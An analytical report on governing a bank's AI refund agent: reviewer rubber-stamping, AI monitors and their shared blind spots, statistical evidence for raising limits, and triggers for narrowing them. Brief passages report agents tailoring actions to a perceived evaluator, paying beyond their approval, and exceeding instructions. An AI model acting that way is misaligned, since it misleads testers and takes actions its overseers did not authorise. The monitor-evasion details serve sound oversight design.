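Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They did worse, with 60% of the excessive actions going ahead. This was mostly because of their approvals rather than their rules, since they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. Yan added some people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain. All the groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so a bank can't find out whether its reviewers are effective by asking them.

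The most discouraging result comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each risky step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

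Anthropic published these figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most of the requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to care. A bank employee with a job to protect would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, though testers who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

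Some reviewers do well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether a court could rule against a defendant who had not responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the two together generally did better than either alone. One likely reason is that these reviewers had specific requirements to check, whereas someone approving a command in the middle of other work has only the general question of whether it looks safe.

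The information on the reviewer's screen also matters, and adding more can make review worse. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found that an agent's coherent reasons for departing from a fraud model's score were a source of misplaced confidence. In *Credit where credit is due*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data behind a decision made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic. A bank would have to test its own screens on each kind of error it wants reviewers to catch.

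Sometimes the reviewer's screen can't show the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, a $130 goodwill credit looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that another agent has just paid $150 on the same claim.

### How approval habits change with experience

Experiments last minutes, but a bank's reviewers would do the job for years. The best field data on longer use comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more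 often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study's text, notes that the product required manual approval by default, so part of the change may be users switching to the setting they preferred once they knew how. People who complete 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent works well. The data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

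Monitoring an AI agent and stepping in when something goes wrong works for a task that takes an hour, such as assembling a loan file, but a refund takes a second, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. A bank also may never learn that it paid a refund it should not have, whereas programmers discover many mistakes when their software fails.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A bank that raised an agent's limit because reviewers approved nearly all its proposals might therefore be relying on approvals that involved little or no checking.

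Users can be much more critical of plans than of single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the tool shows them before starting work. The difference may arise because plans need correcting more often. Still, it seems sensible to ask a loan officer to review an agent's whole approach to a difficult application once, instead of 15 separate steps.

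### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup in London, which did not involve an AI agent, shows what can happen when a firm relies on a person to respond to warnings. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can override, and a hard block cancels the order whatever the trader does. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what followed:

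1. The trader checked the value in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected.
2. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the soft ones without reading the list.
3. Hard blocks cancelled 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion.
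4. A final box showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The order then went to a program that sells shares gradually over the day. Further automatic controls stopped most of it.

| Stage | Companies' shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading program | 284 | $189 billion |
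| Still free to trade after automatic suspensions | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed a strange position on another screen and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then several European share indices had briefly fallen, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The staff monitoring for such errors did not stop it. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate any of 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

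The London system had a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each company's shares, but most of the orders were too small to trigger it. It had no hard limit on the basket's total value. The New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. London did have a soft limit of $100 million on the total, but its warning could not state the amount because the price feed was down. Another control, which suspends trading in a share when its price moves too far, had been loosened from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

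Within two weeks, Citigroup extended the $4 billion limit to London and cut the per-company limit to $250 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

The trader accepted a sale of $196 billion even though the last box was short and correct, so the bad design of the pop-up, with its list of 711 warnings, does not fully explain the error. A warning depends on the attention of someone who has usually just decided to go ahead, whereas a block works without anyone's attention, provided the firm has put it in the right place and set it at a sensible level.

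A person reviewing the refund agent's requests should therefore not be able to approve all of them. If no genuine refund on a card account has ever exceeded $20,000, the payment system should reject a $200,000 refund, with no "approve anyway" button. A real exception can go through the slower process for raising a limit. Warnings are better kept for cases that a person might reasonably decide either way, and there should be few enough of them for reviewers to read.

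### Measuring the reviewers

JPMorgan's letter to the FSB recommends that firms examine patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override to detect rubber-stamping. The letter does not give an approval rate at which a firm should worry, and no single rate would work. If the agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% and a rubber-stamper approves 100%. With 141 cases a day, the perfect reviewer would approve everything on about half of all days.

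Comparing rejection and edit rates is more informative. If the bank assigns cases at random, these rates should be similar across reviewers, so someone who never changes an amount while colleagues change 4% of them is probably not checking amounts. The bank can also compare the same person's rates in the first and last hours of the day.

Time per case helps to identify approvals that cannot have involved a proper check. Yan's participants who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. Nobody can open a receipt, read it and compare it with a card statement in that time. A long review is weak evidence of a proper check, however, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. If the bank imposed a minimum time, reviewers would learn to wait before approving. The bank would learn more by recording whether reviewers opened the relevant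 documents and whether harder cases took longer.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant cases with known errors in their queue, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A bank could take old claims, change the amount or the merchant, and attach a proposed refund that the payment system will never carry out. Some planted cases should instead propose refusing a valid claim. The bank should also include unusual but valid claims, or a reviewer who rejected anything unusual would get a perfect score. The lending experiment suggests that unnecessary overrides are also a problem.

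Suppose the bank plants 100 errors a day, equal to 1% of its 10,000 daily cases. Within a day or two, it can tell whether the whole team catches 80% of them or 40%. One reviewer gets only about 1.4 planted errors a day and needs seven weeks to see 50. If the reviewer catches 40 of those 50, the true catch rate could still be anywhere between about 67% and 89%. Individual scores are therefore too uncertain to rank reviewers by, at least in the first few months.

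The planted cases also raise the error rate that reviewers see from 0.5% to 1.5%. This may make them more alert, so the measured catch rate could be higher than the rate before testing began. The extra alertness is useful, so the bank should keep planting cases at the same rate. It can then use the measured catch rate as *d* in the earlier formula.

Reviewers also need to be free to say no. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers with cases known to be wrong and warns against throughput targets that make overriding the AI bad for a reviewer's career. If a bank pays reviewers by the number of cases they finish, each careful rejection costs them money.

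### Fewer approvals or a different job

One of the two main views on what a bank should do if its reviewers miss many errors is to keep a person on every serious action but send that person far fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* offers a good argument for this because it describes how reviewers tire. By the three-hundredth harmless request, a person is clicking "Approve" automatically and may let a malicious one through. If the refund bank sent people only its 200 most serious cases a day, and they spent 15 minutes on each, it would need about seven reviewers instead of 71.

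Other measures could help those seven stay attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction to approvals, having staff practise without AI, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. The last measure would exclude employees whose bonuses depend on how many disputes the agent closes.

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, a third group saw only the 10 requests that a model had singled out, while the group that reviewed everything saw 18. The third group approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by the group that reviewed everything. Neither group saw enough requests to become very tired, so this is weak evidence about a full day's work, but it suggests that some people approve too readily even when they are fresh.

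The other view is that people should set the limits and software should monitor the agents. The FSB's Sound Practice 10 allows for this, and Breeden's doubts about approving every action are consistent with it. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and err at any of them. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB expects, in its draft, that some monitoring will need a second AI. Some securities regulators are experimenting with what their international body, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

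Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor. Simple rules let clearly harmless actions through. A separate AI model checks the rest before they take effect. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about anything it flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. In tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

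If a monitor performed that well on refunds, it would flag about 41 of the 50 errors in the bank's 10,000 daily cases, along with about 40 good refunds. People would review these 81 cases in four hours, and because half would contain a real mistake, reviewers would have good reason to look closely. About nine errors a day would get through. Assuming the same performance on refunds is generous, because a command that deletes a database is easier to recognise as wrong than a refund for a purchase the customer actually made.

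### Whether the monitor has the same blind spots

The main objection to AI monitors is that they may fail on the same cases as the agent. Anthropic's monitor is itself a Claude model. If the refund agent and its monitor both misunderstand how an airline labels its charges, the monitor will approve the agent's mistakes. An agent with a 0.5% error rate and a monitor with a 17% miss rate would let mistakes through in 0.085% of cases if their errors were independent. That figure would rise to 0.5% if their errors were fully shared, and the bank would believe it had checked those cases.

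A monitor that gives consistent judgments can still be wrong. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a credit-risk assessment system, cites earlier work in which AI judges were highly consistent with themselves but did not necessarily agree with human ratings. The system leaves the final lending decision to a person.

Anthropic replies that its monitor and the agent receive different information. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and a malicious web page can't reach the monitor directly. When Anthropic also gave the monitor the explanations and documents, it was worse at catching overreach.

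This defends well against persuasion, but less well against a misunderstanding that both models share. It also works poorly for refunds. A programmer using Claude Code normally shares the company's interests, so the monitor can treat the user's messages as a reliable statement of what the user wants. The person writing to a refund agent may be a fraudster. A monitor that reads the claim can be fooled by the same lies as the agent, but without the claim it can check the amount and the account but not whether the customer is owed anything.

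People also have blind spots, and may share them with the software. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the monitor blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed, or 5%. Using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. More careful reviewers would have added more, and Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though it has no commercial reason to give that advice.

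The two approaches can work together. A bank could have a software monitor check every refund and send people the cases it flags, the most serious cases, and a random sample of the rest. Using another supplier's model as the monitor would probably reduce the errors it shares with the agent, but would not eliminate them. Where the law gives a customer the right to a human decision, as EU law often does for loan refusals, the monitor can only assist the person deciding.

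The bank can also measure how much the monitor's blind spots overlap with the agent's by testing the monitor on the agent's real mistakes as well as on errors invented by staff. If the monitor misses 17% of the invented errors but 60% of the agent's own, it shares many of the agent's blind spots, and the bank should use the 60% figure when deciding how much the agent may do alone.

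## How much evidence justifies wider authority

Once a bank knows how many mistakes its reviewers and monitors miss, it can use their findings to judge whether an agent should get a higher limit. It must decide how many correct refunds are enough and which ones count. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to the conditions in which the agent will now act. A thousand correct $40 refunds are valid evidence, but they may be almost irrelevant to a $3,000 refund.

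### Five stages

A firm would normally widen an agent's authority in stages. The first is offline testing, in which the agent works on past or invented cases and nothing it does reaches a customer. NatWest, a UK bank, has built an agent that questions customers who report fraud or disputed transactions and sends each case to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent improved classification accuracy on historical cases by 30.6%. Offline tests are inexpensive, and a bank can fill them with rare situations. Hsu and colleagues suggest including hidden hostile instructions, outdated data, network failures and slow handoffs to staff.

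A test on past cases, however, can't show how a customer would respond to the agent. In the test that *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes, each conversation stops at the customer's last message and the agent writes one reply in place of the employee's, so if it asks a sensible question, nobody answers. The marking can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

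An agent may also detect that it is being tested. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) describes a model that was about to post a single $204 credit, reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions", and split the credit in two. The customer got the right amount either way, but a bank wants to know how the agent behaves when it isn't tailoring its actions to an evaluator.

In the second stage, shadow running, the agent records a decision on each live case while employees still make the decisions that take effect. This tests the agent on the bank's current mix of customers, but it measures how often the agent and employees disagree, not how often the agent is wrong. If employees are wrong in 1% of cases, the agent is wrong in 0.5%, and they never err on the same case, they will disagree on 1.5% of cases, and the employees will be wrong in two thirds of those. Someone therefore has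 to decide who was right in each disagreement, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent. The comparison also misses cases that both get wrong in the same way, because these count as agreement.

In the third stage, the agent deals with real customers, and a person approves every action. The bank can now see how customers respond to the agent's questions. But it counts only the errors that reviewers notice, so to interpret the results it also needs to measure what share of errors they catch, by planting cases with known errors.

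In the fourth stage, the agent acts freely and the bank checks a sample of its work. This is the first stage where the bank can see what happens when nobody reads a claim before the agent pays it. Sampling can miss a fault that affects only a few refunds. If a fault spoils 20 refunds and the bank checks a random 5% of all refunds, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. The bank can check large refunds at a higher rate, but it should choose at random within each size group, since employees who pick their own cases will probably pick easy ones.

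In the fifth stage, the bank raises the agent's ceiling. The agent has no record of acting alone on amounts above the old ceiling, so the bank should go back to frequent checks for those amounts.

### Why 3,000 clean cases

Suppose the bank wants to show that the agent pays wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. It checks *n* independent refunds and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

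(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases. The number rises quickly if the bank finds an error or if its checks are incomplete.

| What the bank finds | Refunds to check | Refunds the agent must handle |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One error | 4,740 | 4,740 |
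| Two errors | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| No errors, but reviewers catch only 80% | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| No errors, checking 5% of refunds | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| No errors, checking 5%, with an 80% catch rate | 3,750 | 75,000 |

In the fourth row, reviewers catch 80% of errors, so they see an error rate of 0.8*p* when the true rate is *p*, and the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*). An agent that makes 2,400 payments a day would take about a month to reach the 75,000 in the last row.

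A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate the bank allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A bank that plans for exactly 3,000 cases will often have to extend the trial, and it should decide beforehand how.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that the refunds are independent of each other. Suppose the 3,000 refunds involve 300 merchants, with ten refunds each, and the agent gets either all of a merchant's refunds right or all of them wrong. The bank then has only 300 independent cases, and the upper bound is 1%. If refunds from the same merchant are only partly correlated, at 0.2, a standard correction divides the number of refunds by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. That leaves the equivalent of about 1,070 independent cases and a bound of 0.28%, nearly three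 times the bank's original figure.

Running the same test case many times creates a similar illusion. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that if an agent attempts *M* tasks *N* times each, the variance of its average score is

(τ² + *q*/*N*) / *M*,

where τ² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks and *q* is the average randomness of a single attempt. Extra attempts reduce only the *q*/*N* part. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. The 400 attempts were worth about as much as 47 independent cases.

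More attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks either. Suppose that in three months the bank checks 30,000 refunds below $500 and 260 above $2,000. If the agent gets 2% of the large ones wrong, those errors add less than 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate. That is too little to notice, so the bank has to calculate a separate bound for each range of amounts.

Customers and fraudsters also respond to the limit. If the bank stops reviewing claims above $500, larger false claims become more attractive, and the bank can't learn much from past cases about how many will arrive. It could raise the limit for a random tenth of accounts and compare them with the rest. This is better than guessing, but it will probably understate the increase in false claims, because fraudsters need time to discover the change.

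### Looking at the results every week

A manager who wants a higher limit will check the figures often and request the increase when they are good. Suppose the bank's rule is to promote the agent after any 3,000 consecutive clean cases, with the count restarting after each error. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the count can restart indefinitely, the agent will eventually pass, after about 19,000 cases on average.

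Keeping the errors in the count helps but doesn't solve the problem. The bank might promote the agent at 3,000 cases with no errors, at 4,740 with one, at 6,300 with two, and so on. Each bound is correct on its own, but by the time the bank has allowed for four errors, the same agent has about a 12% chance of having passed.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and check the results once. This is hard with an agent that moves money, because the bank must watch for faults anyway. A sequential test lets the bank check the results after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies.

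The bank first defines a good agent and a bad one, with error rates of, say, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. It then keeps a ratio that starts at 1. After each checked refund, it multiplies the ratio by how much likelier that result is with the good agent than with the bad one:

- A correct refund multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008.
- A wrong refund multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2.

The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20. If the ratio falls to 1/20, the bank ends the trial and repairs the agent. A bad agent has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, however often the bank checks the ratio.

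An agent that makes no errors passes after about 3,740 refunds, about 740 more than if the bank checked the results only once, at the end. Each error adds roughly 2,010 refunds to the number required, and three errors in the first 2,200 refunds end the trial. The test still assumes that cases are independent and that reviewers catch every error, so the bank has to correct for both assumptions.

### How reliable agents were in 2026

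Bank-World, which Rupawalla published in October 2026, reports the most recent results on banking work. It covers tests of four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. In single-turn tasks the agent received its instructions at the start, while in multi-turn tasks a simulated employee supplied information, approved actions and changed instructions along the way.

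| Model | Single-turn attempts passed | Single-turn tasks passed all 8 times | Multi-turn attempts passed | Multi-turn tasks passed all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |

Some of the failures bear directly on payment limits. In nine tasks that required approval, agents made the payment in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they lacked approval or paid the wrong amount. Grok 4.7 never made either error. In one attempt, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. The payment system described earlier, which checks each transfer against its approval, would have stopped that transfer.

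Such a system would not have stopped another common failure. In a task about returned purchases, all four models charged the customer twice for the same fees, deducting them when calculating the credit and then collecting them again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts across the four models. Agents also left required actions undone in 30% of the single-turn attempts in which their main decision was correct.

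Rupawalla concludes that firms should not yet use agents unsupervised for financial workflows. This seems right for the workflows tested, but many of the tasks are more intricate than a card refund, so the pass rates do not predict a refund agent's error rate. The pass rates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Sol's 55% pass rate runs from 39.5% to 70%, because its 200 attempts cover only 25 tasks.

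Consistency varies widely between models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including auto insurance claims and refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of tasks all 20 times.

Claude Opus 5 was dependable on nearly half the tasks and unreliable on most of the others. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). This unevenness is encouraging for a bank that widens authority one type of case at a time, provided the bank can identify in advance the types the agent handles dependably. The bank can't rely on the agent to report its failures, because many failed attempts ended normally after the agent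 had made valid changes to the records.

An agent can also reach the correct result without following the required procedure. In an example from *CXBench* (2026), two agents file the same dispute for a bank customer, but only one provides a required notice. Across 840 attempts at customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and other services, 69% produced the right outcome, but only 14% also followed the required process. A firm that checked only outcomes would have missed a breach of procedure in about four out of five apparent successes.

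Older models did worse on investment banking work, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. In *BankerToolBench* (April 2026), the best model, GPT-5.4, passed 16% of tasks once and 13% in all three attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Newer models broke rules less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they remained inconsistent between attempts, and rewording an instruction could still change the result. In the customer-service test, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, so later ones may do better. Even so, a bank should measure consistency separately rather than assume a more capable model is consistent.

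### Three rules for promotion

The simplest rule is a fixed score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live use. Hsu and colleagues also want firms to set pass-or-fail thresholds before testing. With a fixed score, nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results, and internal audit can easily check whether the agent met it.

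Choosing the score is difficult because larger refunds require greater certainty. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that developers can improve a score without fixing the underlying faults. An average can also hide new weaknesses. In one comparison by Milletarì and Kundu, further training raised a model's average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks from 48% to 62%, but the rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those declines were probably due to chance, but a bank giving wider authority to the retrained agent would want to know which tasks were affected.

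A second rule is to widen the agent's authority when it performs at least as well as staff. The bank already accepts its employees' mistakes, so it seems odd to hold back a better agent because it isn't perfect. The comparison also requires the bank to measure its employees' error rate, which it may never have done.

The nearest published evidence is about customer satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports live experiments with five agents, one of which helps customers who are behind on personal loans. On a score based on customers' willingness to recommend the service, four of the five came within about 1 to 10 percentage points of expert staff. This score is useful, but it doesn't show whether the agents made the right decisions, because a customer who receives a refund the bank doesn't owe will probably be satisfied too.

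Showing that the agent is no worse than staff also takes many cases. If both are wrong 1% of the time, the bank needs about 4,900 cases from each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent's error rate is at most half a percentage point higher. Even if the agent passes this test, its errors are more likely than the staff's to happen all at once. And if the employees are overworked and careless, matching them is a low standard.

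The third rule is to widen authority as long as the expected loss stays within the bank's risk appetite, which ties the decision to the sum the board has accepted. Because expected loss depends on the size of each refund, the rule can justify different limits for different actions. It also lets the bank weigh losses against the cost of waiting. But it relies on estimates. A bank that uses the agent's observed error rate will be too optimistic after a short trial, so it should use the upper confidence bound on that rate. The bank also still needs a cumulative ceiling, and minimum requirements for harms it can't price.

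### From $500 to $3,000

Suppose the refund agent's ceiling has risen from $150 to $500. The head of disputes asks for $3,000, the amount the break-even formula originally gave, and cites 30,000 refunds below $500 with almost no mistakes. Those refunds support keeping the ceiling at $500. The relevant evidence for raising it is the agent's proposals above $500, which employees have reviewed for the past 13 weeks.

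As before, a review costs $6, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and the bank recovers half of what it wrongly pays. The possible loss in the table is the loss if the true error rate is at its 95% upper bound.

| Refund size | Average refund | Proposals reviewed | Errors found | Upper bound on error rate | Possible yearly loss | Yearly review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500–$1,000 | $700 | 2,600 | 2 | 0.30% | $11,000 | $62,400 |
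| $1,000–$2,000 | $1,350 | 1,040 | 1 | 0.57% | $16,000 | $25,000 |
| $2,000–$3,000 | $2,400 | 260 | 0 | 1.44% | $18,000 | $6,200 |

The largest refunds are the only group with no known errors, but the upper bound on their error rate is the highest because there are so few of them. They make up 7% of the proposals and 40% of the possible loss.

All three rules could lead the bank to approve the full $3,000 request. The agent would meet a fixed score of 99.5%, since reviewers found three errors in 3,900 proposals. It would also pass a comparison with staff if employees are wrong on 0.4% of refunds this size, because the upper bound on its error rate across all 3,900 proposals is about 0.25%. The total possible loss of $45,000 would fit within the $200,000 a year that the committee allotted to this agent, if earlier uses have left enough of it.

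Comparing savings and likely losses row by row gives a better answer. Up to $2,000, dropping the reviews saves far more than the bank is likely to lose. Above $2,000, it saves $6,200 a year but could add about $14,400 in losses, counting only the errors that reviewers would have caught. On this evidence, the bank should raise the ceiling to $2,000.

Refusing to raise the limit at all would also be a mistake. Reviewing the refunds between $500 and $2,000 costs about $87,000 a year and prevents at most about $22,000 in losses, so each week of delay wastes more than $1,200 and keeps customers waiting. The FSB draft notes more generally that a firm that doesn't adopt AI may be less able to manage risks such as fraud.

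Waiting costs much less for the largest refunds. Dropping review of a typical $2,400 refund makes sense only after about 600 clean cases, which will take another 17 weeks at 20 cases a week. The reviews during that time will cost about $2,000 and add to the evidence. If an error turns up, the bank will need about 950 cases instead, and it might have to restart the count if the model changes materially.

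The bank should also plan for fraudsters to notice the new ceiling. Refunds between $500 and $2,000 normally come to about $35,000 a day, so the bank could cap them at $50,000 a day and, for the first few months, have employees check a third of them after payment. If false claims increase, the cap limits the loss while the bank works out whether $2,000 was too high.

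## Narrowing, renewing and recording limits

The refund agent's new $2,000 ceiling is based on 13 weeks of claims handled by one version of a model for one mix of customers. If the supplier replaces that model next month, the bank will have accurate figures for an agent it no longer runs. When a bank widens a limit, it should therefore also decide what would make it narrow the limit again and when its approval will expire.

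### What should prompt a change

The bank can respond to bad news by retesting the agent to find out whether the old evidence still applies, narrowing the limit so that people handle more of the cases, or suspending the agent's power to take an action at all. The responses in the FSB draft are graded in a similar way. Mild concern might warrant more testing and closer monitoring, while worse results might lead a firm to confine the system to lower-risk work for a time.

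A revision trigger fixes the response in advance, so that nobody has to win an argument about it while the agent is still paying.

| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned model update | The supplier offers a new version | Retest before switching |
| Unannounced model update | The version in the logs changes overnight | Narrow, then retest |
| Tool update | The transaction database changes its date format | Retest every action that uses the tool |
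| Rise in errors | Checks find five wrong refunds in a week | Narrow |
| Rise in overrides | Reviewers change 6% of proposals, up from 2% | Retest both the agent and the reviewers |
| Incident | The agent pays a stranger's account | Suspend payments |
| New customer group | The bank buys a smaller lender | Suspend for those customers until tests cover them |
| Change in law | Customers gain a right to a human decision on some claims | Narrow before the law takes effect |
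| Weakened control | The software that checks payments fails | Suspend; narrow if a lesser control fails |
| Supplier news | The supplier reports that its agents exceeded instructions | Retest |

The choice depends mostly on how much harm the agent could do before the bank understands the problem. A payment to a stranger's account means a hard block has failed, so the bank can't rely on the other limits in the same system until it knows why. More overrides could mean the agent has got worse, or that a stricter reviewer has joined the team.

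Suspending an agent also doesn't correct the mistakes it has already made. If a faulty tool update went live nine days before anyone noticed, the agent has made 21,600 payments in that time, and staff have to work out which ones to recheck.

A trigger based on errors needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the agent usually gets 0.1% of refunds wrong, and staff check 5% of the 2,400 refunds it pays each day, which comes to 840 checks a week. They will find a little under one error a week on average, but sometimes two or three by chance.

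| Errors found in a week | How often, at the usual 0.1% | Chance in the first week if the rate rises to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Once in 19 weeks | 79% |
| 4 or more | Once in 93 weeks | 60% |
| 5 or more | Once in 11 years | 41% |

If the bank narrowed the limit after three errors, it would do so needlessly almost three times a year. If it waited for five, it would probably miss a fivefold rise in errors during the first week. It could use both numbers, drawing a larger sample after three errors and narrowing the limit at once after five.

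News from AI suppliers is harder to turn into a rule. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases of their own agents going beyond their instructions. A bank that uses either company's models should look into such reports even if its own figures are normal, because Galletti warns that an agent's unexpected steps can be hard to spot as they happen. Staff can check whether the bank's agent could do the same thing and which control would stop it, then test that control. If they have no answer within a week, the bank should narrow the limit.

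Suspending the agent after every such report would be a mistake because it would penalise suppliers that publish their problems and give banks a reason to prefer suppliers that don't.

### Approvals that run out

A trigger works only if somebody, or some software, notices the event. An expiry date works even if nobody notices anything.

Hsu and colleagues give each Profile a validity window. In both of their worked examples it is one month, or until a material change if that comes sooner. They also attach an invalidation list in a form that software can read. These changes would ordinarily void a Profile:

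- using the agent in a new domain, such as business cards as well as personal ones;
- adding a more consequential class of action;
- removing a critical control;
- giving the agent new access, or changing its owner;
- rearranging a group of agents so that they can delegate in new ways;
- changing the model or the software around it in a way that can alter the behaviour the firm tested.

Other changes require only a partial retest, and some have no effect on the claim. In one example, a supplier ships a new model version for a bank's payment-exceptions agent. The change matches an entry on the list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

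Suspending a Profile withdraws the claim that the agent is reliable, but it doesn't by itself stop the agent. Under the proposed standard, a firm with an unprofiled agent must fix the gap, suspend the work or document that it accepts a high risk. For the refund agent, the right fallback depends on why the approval ended. If the approval has only expired, the ceiling can return to $500 because the older evidence still applies. If the model has changed, that evidence may not apply either, and the bank should return to a $150 ceiling or approve every refund itself.

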